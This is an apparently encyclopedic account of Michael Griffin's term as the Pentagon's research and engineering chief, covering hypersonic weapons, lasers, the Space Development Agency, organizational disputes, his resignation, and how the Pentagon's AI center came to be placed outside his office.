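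Griffin believed the United States had led in hypersonics ten or fifteen years earlier and had let the work lapse. DARPA had essentially one wind tunnel it could use for hypersonic research, at NASA's Langley center in Virginia, and he said at least twenty test sites needed renovation. After the Navy flew a successful long-range experiment, he asked its leaders why they could not fly the next one that August. He reminded the House committee that the country had built an atomic bomb in three years.

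Griffin had secured attention and money for hypersonic weapons, but developing them was still slow. Ambrose (2018) reported in *New DOD R&D Chief Outlines Vision for Jumpstarting Military Innovation* that, the day after the House hearing, the Pentagon announced plans to give Lockheed Martin nearly $1 billion to develop a hypersonic missile. The Air Force canceled that missile in 2020 in favor of another. After failed tests, it decided in 2023 not to buy the second missile, but in 2025 it asked for money to buy it after all. The Army missed its 2023 target for fielding a hypersonic battery and first fired the missile successfully from its own launcher in December 2024.

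Lasers came next because he thought the United States was ahead and was wasting its lead. He wanted them to protect troops from drones, let tanker aircraft defend themselves and eventually destroy missiles from orbit. His targets were:

| Laser | Power | Griffin's estimate in April 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| On an Army combat vehicle | 100 kilowatts | Within a few years |
| On an Air Force tanker | 300 kilowatts | Five or six years |
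| In space, for missile defense | 1 megawatt | Ten years |

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had demonstrated 35 kilowatts by combining the beams of fiber lasers, so the space weapon would need almost thirty times that power. Representative Mike Rogers, who supported the work, complained that such weapons had been "five years away forever." Griffin replied that they were achievable if the Pentagon unified its scattered programs and persisted.

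Lockheed Martin delivered a 300-kilowatt laser to the Pentagon in 2022, within Griffin's schedule. Mounting one on a vehicle or aircraft is harder, because it also needs electricity, cooling and precise aim while moving. The lasers that the Army mounted on Stryker combat vehicles and sent abroad for trials in 2024 had 50 kilowatts of power, half of Griffin's target. No Air Force tanker had a laser by the end of that year. His deadline for the space laser falls in 2028.

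### The Space Development Agency

Defenders also have to track a hypersonic missile along its whole route, which is easier from above. Griffin proposed tracking them with many small satellites in low orbit, an idea he knew from SDIO. In September 2018 Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan asked him and Air Force Secretary Heather Wilson for separate plans for an agency to develop new military satellites. SpaceNews reported that Griffin recommended creating an agency to take over the next generation of space programs. Wilson opposed this in a 16-page memo and suggested giving the work to the Air Force's Space Rapid Capabilities Office. Shanahan at first seemed to back down, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Appears to Concede USAF Point in Space Force Tug-of-War* (2018). But on March 12, 2019, as acting defense secretary, he established the Space Development Agency under Griffin.

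Shanahan explained the reasoning in the Department of Defense's *Establishment of the Space Development Agency* (2019). China and Russia were preparing to attack American satellites, and existing satellites could not easily track hypersonic weapons. The new agency would put a large network of sensors and data relays in low orbit. An enemy would gain little by destroying one satellite, and the network would lose capacity gradually rather than all at once.

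In memos reported by Air Force Times (2019), Wilson objected that the agency duplicated existing offices and that the Pentagon had not properly planned its later transfer to the proposed Space Force. She also wrote that nobody had finished analyzing whether many small satellites would survive an attack better than other designs at a similar price. Griffin answered that no one else was building the relay network. He also said that large organizations seldom welcome new ideas and that the Air Force had once resisted long-range missiles and unmanned aircraft. That history may explain the opposition, but it does not show whether the small satellites would survive an attack better. Losing one relay out of more than a hundred does little damage, but a cyberattack or design flaw could affect all of them at once.

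She also doubted the promised savings. The Pentagon planned to cut 130 military and civilian jobs elsewhere and create 112 at the agency, a net saving of 18 jobs, but that figure left out the agency's 113 planned contractors. Representatives Ted Lieu and Ken Calvert called the agency "an organizational solution to a process problem" in a letter quoted by Lieu's office. They also objected to moving satellite work away from southern California, where both had their districts.

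The agency's first director, Fred Kennedy, resigned in June 2019 after about three months. Griffin had chosen him from DARPA partly because Kennedy favored commercial products, but the two disagreed about how much to rely on them. Kennedy said he would gladly lease services from companies with large satellite networks. Griffin was more cautious about putting missile-tracking sensors on satellites the government did not own, according to a former official who spoke to Air Force Magazine. At NASA, Griffin had similarly relied on companies to carry cargo but not crews. Another source said that Griffin's office had blocked some of Kennedy's hires and kept him from asking companies for proposals. Derek Tournear, who worked for Griffin on space technology, succeeded Kennedy.

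After Congress created the Space Force in December 2019, the dispute shifted to when the agency should join the new service. The new Air Force Secretary, Barbara Barrett, wanted an early transfer. Griffin, his deputy Lisa Porter and Tournear argued in June 2020 that the agency needed time outside the traditional purchasing system. Congress had set a deadline of October 2022, and the agency joined the Space Force that month.

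Todd Harrison, a defense budget analyst, doubted in 2019 that the agency would last a year. It survived but has been slower than planned. Kennedy wanted the first operational satellites in 2022. Albon (2025) reported in *Space Development Agency delays next launch amid supply chain woes* that the agency later planned to start launching them in September 2024, then postponed several times because of supply problems. The first 21 launched in September 2025. The full group is supposed to have 126 data-relay satellites and 28 missile-tracking satellites.

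A launch on July 16, 2026 brought the relays in orbit to 63, half the planned number. The laser links meant to connect them were still unproven, according to Space Daily's *On July 16, 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites* (2026). Without those links, the satellites cannot pass data around the world as Griffin intended. In August, Jewett reported in *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster* (2026) that tests of the newest satellites were going much faster after a slow start.

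### The Strategic Capabilities Office and JASON

Ash Carter created the Strategic Capabilities Office in 2012, when he was deputy defense secretary. It later reported directly to him as defense secretary, but in 2018 the Pentagon placed it under Griffin, who wanted to move it into DARPA. He told reporters that he and Porter were personally reviewing dozens of projects in a $1.4 billion portfolio and had run out of time, and that DARPA already had people to do this (C4ISRNet).

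The Joint Staff and three major military commands objected to the move. They argued that DARPA works on hard problems without a fixed timetable, while the office tries to get equipment to troops within two to five years. The move would also have put the office four levels below the defense secretary. This fit awkwardly with Griffin's complaint that layers of approval slowed the Pentagon, although his alternative was to hire more managers of his own.

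The office's director, Chris Shank, an old friend of Griffin's, left in June 2019. Shank said he had resigned because he believed in the office's mission, according to Breaking Defense's *Top DoD Official Shank Resigns; SCO Moving To DARPA* (2019). Griffin said Shank had first supported the move to DARPA and then sent Congress a package opposing it, which was "just not allowed." Griffin had asked for the resignation, so both accounts can be true. Congress settled the matter by moving the office from Griffin to the deputy defense secretary.

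Griffin lost a similar dispute over JASON, a group of prominent scientists who advise the government. In 2019 he tried to end the Pentagon's standing contract with the group, and his office said it would be more efficient to pay for studies one at a time. Other agencies also used the contract. Griffin reportedly tried to stop the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, from taking it over. Blocking that transfer could have ended the group, but Congress gave the contract to the under secretary for acquisition (Thomas, 2020, *Kratsios Steps In After Griffin Resigns as Pentagon R&D Head*).

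### The research budget

During Griffin's term, the Pentagon's budget for research, development, testing and evaluation rose about 42 percent, from $74 billion to $105 billion. His share of the increase can't be calculated, but it was probably small, because he could not direct the armed services' money and Congress decided the final amounts. The increase paid for more work on hypersonic weapons, space technology and microelectronics, all of which he promoted. However, the National Defense Strategy, published a month before he took office, already included hypersonic weapons, and he told the Senate that he had not contributed to the strategy.

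The budget for science and technology, which covers the earlier stages of research, is a better indication of his influence. The 2021 request was lower than the previous year's. Griffin told a House subcommittee that he had argued for growth but that the Pentagon had to choose among many good programs (House Armed Services Committee, *Reviewing Department of Defense Science and Technology Strategy, Policy, and Programs*, 2021). By his account, the Army's share grew by 6 percent, the Navy's grew by 1 percent, and the Air Force's kept pace with inflation. The share for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where Griffin worked, fell by 4 percent. A year earlier, Congress had added nearly $2 billion to make up for a low request.

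### Resignation and later business

In June 2020 Griffin and Porter told their staff that they would leave together on July 10 for "a private-sector opportunity." Porter had also worked for him at NASA, where she ran aeronautics research. Insiders told Breaking Defense that Deputy Defense Secretary David Norquist had been pressing them to go, and that both had recently said they would stay for several more months. For a year and a half, there had been reports of employees complaining about toxic leadership. *'Smartest guy in the room'* (Bertuca, Doubleday and Sherman, 2019) reported accounts of turf fights and abrasive behavior from more than a dozen current and former officials.

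The House Armed Services Committee was also pushing the Pentagon to consider taking the Missile Defense Agency away from his office. Most of these accounts came from unnamed sources, and no one reported that any one event forced the resignations. Defense Secretary Mark Esper publicly praised the pair for "a legacy of excellence."

Griffin and Porter did pursue the business opportunity, founding a consulting firm called LogiQ. In 2020 Griffin also joined the board of Rocket Lab, which launches small satellites and flies a version of its rocket to test hypersonic technology. In 2024 Rocket Lab announced a contract worth up to $515 million to build 18 satellites for the Space Development Agency. Griffin later took a role at Castelion, a company founded by former SpaceX employees to build hypersonic missiles. Both companies work in fields he promoted in office, so he has since had a business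 interest when speaking about those fields. This does not show that he set his priorities for private gain. He named hypersonic weapons as his first priority in a March 2018 speech, which Ambrose quoted, and Castelion was founded in 2022.

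## Artificial intelligence in Griffin's Pentagon office

In the spring of 2018 Griffin expected to run a new center that would bring together the Pentagon's work on artificial intelligence. Less than eleven weeks after Griffin announced the center, the deputy defense secretary gave it to the Chief Information Officer, who is in charge of the Pentagon's computing, networks and data. Griffin's office kept the longer-term research.

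### How AI reached his office

At his confirmation hearing in January 2018, Griffin called for "new and aggressive investment" in a list of fields that began with autonomous systems, artificial intelligence and machine learning (*Statement of Michael D. Griffin*, 2018). Machine learning software, the source of most recent progress in AI, finds patterns in examples instead of following rules a programmer has written.

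In his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Griffin said the Pentagon should build on commercial investment in AI but would also have to do some development itself, because in this field "trust is necessary and challenging to attain." He did not say whether he meant software that gives reliable results or protection against tampering, which concerned him in his next answer, on microprocessors.

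The committee also asked how his job would differ from the Chief Information Officer's. Griffin said he would be responsible for research and development in information technology, and the Chief Information Officer for policy on its use. He expected the technology to change so fast that it would drive the policy. He did not say who would deliver finished software to the armed forces, a job that became the AI center's main task.

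The idea for a center came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In October 2016 the board recommended a central organization "to propel applied research" in AI, according to GovAI's *JAIC* (2018). The organization would coordinate research across the Pentagon, work with universities and private laboratories, and teach officials what the technology could do. The board compared AI's importance to that of nuclear weapons and, later, stealth aircraft and precision munitions.

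Defense Secretary Jim Mattis told Congress on April 12, 2018 that he was considering a joint office for AI. The next day, at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, Griffin said his own office was creating it. He expected parts of the intelligence agencies to join and said the joint office would not resemble the large office that manages the F-35 fighter, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon launching joint office focused on artificial intelligence* (2018). He had not yet decided where to put the joint office or who should lead it.

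On April 17 Griffin told the House Armed Services Committee that he believed the center "comes under my area." He said the Pentagon's AI projects needed more focus. He had been told there were 592 of them but could not verify the number.

Later counts differed depending on what officials called AI. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the center's first director, counted 511 projects for fiscal year 2018, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021). He included only projects with AI as their primary focus. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019), Chief Information Officer Dana Deasy said he thought some of the projects were closer to ordinary business analytics. On any count, the Pentagon had hundreds of projects,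 and no one was in charge of them all.

### Griffin's priorities and Schmidt's

Griffin had explained his interest in AI a few days before the announcement, at a conference on the future of war. "We don't have a mature adult in front of us" in AI, he said, but "an infant." *DoD Official Highlights Value of Artificial Intelligence to Future Warfare* (Broadway, 2018) reported his argument that because AI might still bring real advantages, the United States could not let only other countries gain them. He said there might be an AI arms race but that "we are not yet in it."

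His main example was drone swarms. A small one had attacked a Russian air base in Syria in January 2018. Griffin said weapons directed by people could deal with one or two drones, but he doubted they could deal with 103, and asked what would happen with 1,000 (Center for Public Integrity (2018)). An operator who needed ten seconds for each drone would take more than seventeen minutes to deal with 103. Griffin said no defense against swarms could be proved the best, so the Pentagon might have to settle for "a pretty good scheme."

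Before Griffin took office, the administration sent Congress a budget that proposed increasing spending on drones and other unmanned systems by 25 percent, to $9.39 billion. The Center for Public Integrity still attributed the increase partly to his views.

Griffin also thought immigration rules were keeping AI experts away. He told a panel in 2018 that computing power was "nice to have," but that the country first had to attract the best minds. He said it had made itself less welcoming to them since the attacks of September 11, 2001, but he named no specific policy, according to Inside Defense. Schmidt had made the same complaint the previous November, when he asked whether Americans would rather have talented Iranians build AI in the United States or somewhere else.

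Foreign citizens generally cannot get security clearances, so the Pentagon would benefit mainly through universities and companies. That December, Griffin's deputy, Lisa Porter, warned Congress that China was recruiting researchers partly to obtain American technology. She wanted research offices to stay alert but did not propose excluding foreign researchers.

Schmidt and Griffin testified together on April 17 and agreed on almost everything except the top priority, which for Griffin was hypersonic weapons. Schmidt said AI was "first among a number of firsts." He pointed to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and said the Pentagon was poorly prepared, with much of its data not stored anywhere useful and most of its contractors not yet able to build AI systems.

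Griffin based his ranking on a weapon he believed China already had and the United States could not stop, while Schmidt based his on a technology that could improve almost everything the military did, including its defenses against drone swarms. Each favored a field close to his own experience. Griffin had worked on missile defense in the 1980s, and Schmidt was still a technical adviser to Google's parent company, although he was testifying only for the board. When a member asked about military robots, Griffin said he was "only cursorily familiar" with the American work.

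Private companies were leading in AI, whereas the government had controlled the development of the atomic bomb and the space program. Representative Rick Larsen raised this as a problem for both men. Griffin answered that the Pentagon wanted AI for defense problems, not commercial ones, and that those problems would attract specialists. Defense problems already attracted some specialists, but thousands of Google employees had just objected to working on one.

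### Project Maven and its critics

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work had started that project, Maven, in April 2017 to process drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State. In his founding memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he wrote that the Pentagon had taken only "tentative steps" in AI and had to move much faster.

People train such software by marking vehicles, buildings and other objects in many frames of video, and the software adjusts itself until its labels match theirs. It can then find and follow similar objects in new video, which leaves analysts more time to interpret what it finds. In 2017, Maven had about a dozen staff and a budget of $70 million, and it relied on contractors.

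Officials liked how quickly Maven had delivered, and some wanted "a Project Maven factory," according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Building an AI Product Factory*. The armed services would bring problems to the new center, which would find the computers, contractors and academics to solve them. As of April 2018, the plan was to have about 200 staff within two years. Secondary efforts might include research on more advanced AI and on using AI safely and ethically.

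General Stephen Wilson, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, said a trained analyst might identify pictures correctly 75 percent of the time, while computers could process a thousand a minute with 99 percent accuracy. The 99 percent figure means little without details of the pictures used to test the computers. Porter later told Congress that software trained on internet images generally does worse on images from drones or satellites.

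Google was one of Maven's contractors. The employees wrote in their letter that the company "should not be in the business of war" and should not help with surveillance that could end in killing. Wilson replied that the military had not explained the project carefully enough. His reply did not address their objection because Maven, although it fired no weapons, could help analysts find people to attack. Google later said it would not seek further work on the project.

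Other critics were concerned about weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. As representatives of 120 countries met in Geneva that April, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons. In July AI researchers and companies signed a pledge not to help build lethal autonomous weapons, warning that such weapons could set off an arms race no one could manage. The first projects of the Pentagon's new AI center included helicopter maintenance and disaster relief, which the pledge did not cover, so Futurism overstated the conflict when it wrote that the center seemed "directly at odds" with the signatories.

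The warning about an arms race was harder to answer. Griffin argued that rivals must not be the only ones to benefit from AI, but every country can make the same argument. If all of them act on it, the result is the race the critics feared. A treaty could in principle stop this, but inspectors would struggle to tell whether a drone's software lets it attack without a person's approval.

Griffin said little about these questions in public that spring. The Senate committee's 168 written questions included none on autonomous weapons or human control. A House member asked Schmidt, rather than Griffin, how to overcome the doubts about Maven, and Schmidt said he expected the industry to agree on principles for using AI. In his written answers, House testimony and reported conference remarks, Griffin did not say whether a person should have to approve an attack. His doubts about human-directed defenses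 were about shooting down drones and do not show what he thought about machines attacking people. A Pentagon directive from 2012 already required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

The Pentagon gave the work on AI ethics to the Defense Innovation Board rather than to Griffin's office. The board began drafting principles in July 2018 with help from the new center, and the Pentagon adopted them in February 2020.

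### Under the Chief Information Officer

On June 27, 2018, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan, who is not related to the general, ordered Deasy to set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). Deasy was new to the Pentagon. At the April hearing, Griffin had said a new Chief Information Officer would soon arrive from the financial industry.

Deasy had 30 days to propose the first large projects, which were to launch within the next 90 days. Military Times reported in *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018) that the center was also supposed to take over Maven. The Pentagon estimated that the JAIC would cost $1.7 billion over six years.

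The armed services had to coordinate any AI project costing more than $15 million a year with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) described this as oversight of almost all military AI, but the center had less power than that. In *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2019), General Shanahan told senators he would not control the projects or their money. He wanted the projects to share tools, data practices and testing methods. The threshold also left out small projects that might matter later. He gave the example of a $200,000 university study that could be exactly what the Pentagon needed, but that the center might not know about.

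In his order, Patrick Shanahan explained that the Pentagon needed a center to deliver AI faster, spread it more widely and coordinate the work. National Law Review's *Covington Artificial Intelligence Update* (2018), a summary of the order by lawyers at Covington & Burling, gives no reason for choosing the Chief Information Officer to run the center. Deasy came closest to giving one in December, when he told a House subcommittee that AI needed one group focused on getting systems into use and another on where the science was going.

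He had a good case for running the first group. He had predicted that data would be the center's first obstacle, because officials often did not know where it came from, who owned it or whether they had duplicates. Machine learning also needs a lot of computing power and storage, and Deasy was planning a shared cloud system to provide both. Griffin had played down computing power in favor of talent, but Porter listed it among current AI's needs.

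The case for Griffin's office was that AI was not yet ordinary software that officials could buy and install. His organization included the Defense Innovation Unit and DARPA, which had funded AI work for decades. The Defense Innovation Board had also originally proposed a research center.

Which case is stronger depends on the task. Predicting when a helicopter will need repairs mainly requires collecting good maintenance records, and a mechanic can often catch a wrong prediction. Identifying targets in combat requires software that still works when an enemy is trying to fool it, which was an unsolved research problem. The JAIC began with tasks like predicting repairs, so putting it under Deasy made sense at the time.

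### What stayed with Griffin

Porter represented Griffin's office at the December hearing. She said AI offered real opportunities but had attracted a lot of "hype and confusion," and she listed its weaknesses and the work under way on them:

| Weakness | Planned response |
|---|---|
| Systems built for commercial goals may not suit military tasks | The JAIC would measure how well they worked in practice |
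| Training takes enormous amounts of data, which people must prepare | DARPA would look for methods that need less data |
| Systems do badly on data unlike their training data | DARPA would try building knowledge of physics into them |
| They cannot explain their results, so they are hard to trust | DARPA's Explainable AI program |
| They need a lot of computing power | New designs for use on the battlefield |
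| An enemy can fool them | DARPA's AI Next campaign |

As an example of the last weakness, Porter described how researchers at Berkeley had made an AI system read a stop sign as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign by putting tape on it. In March 2019, Peter Highnam, DARPA's deputy director, showed senators two pictures of a panda that looked the same to a person. One contained faint added noise, and a highly trained system identified it as a gibbon with great confidence. The system had learned which patterns of pixels usually go with the word "panda," but not what a panda is. An enemy who understood those patterns could use them as camouflage.

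DARPA planned to spend $2 billion over five years on its AI Next campaign. It wanted systems that could reason about a situation and explain their conclusions. In one part of the campaign, it awarded contracts within 90 days of announcing a topic, instead of the usual six to nine months. The first round produced 16 awards of about $1 million each. By March 2019, DARPA had announced six topics and invested about $45 million.

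Porter and Deasy divided the work by time. The JAIC would put AI into use right away, the Defense Innovation Unit would look for commercial products that could be ready in one or two years, and DARPA would work on harder problems. Porter said the United States was still ahead in AI, largely because of its universities, but could lose its lead.

The weak point was handing projects over from one office to another. Pentagon leaders had warned of such a gap when Congress established Griffin's job, and the Pentagon had now created one in AI. Highnam was glad that the JAIC would take on the engineering and maintenance that follow research. But General Shanahan said in March 2019 that he and DARPA were still discussing how to transfer projects and had not chosen any. The handover from the Defense Innovation Unit was further along. The unit had tested commercial software for predicting repairs on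 Army and Air Force equipment, and the JAIC planned to extend the software's use.

The JAIC was also still small, with nearly 30 people in December 2018.

### The center's later moves

When Griffin resigned in July 2020, the JAIC was still under the Chief Information Officer. Six months later, in the defense law for 2021, Congress had the JAIC's director report to the deputy defense secretary instead and gave the center limited authority to award its own contracts.

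In December 2021 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The following year it absorbed the JAIC, the office of the Pentagon's chief data officer and the Defense Digital Service, a small team of software specialists. This put data, software and AI under one official, who also reported to the deputy secretary.

In August 2025 the Pentagon moved that office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Griffin's old post.
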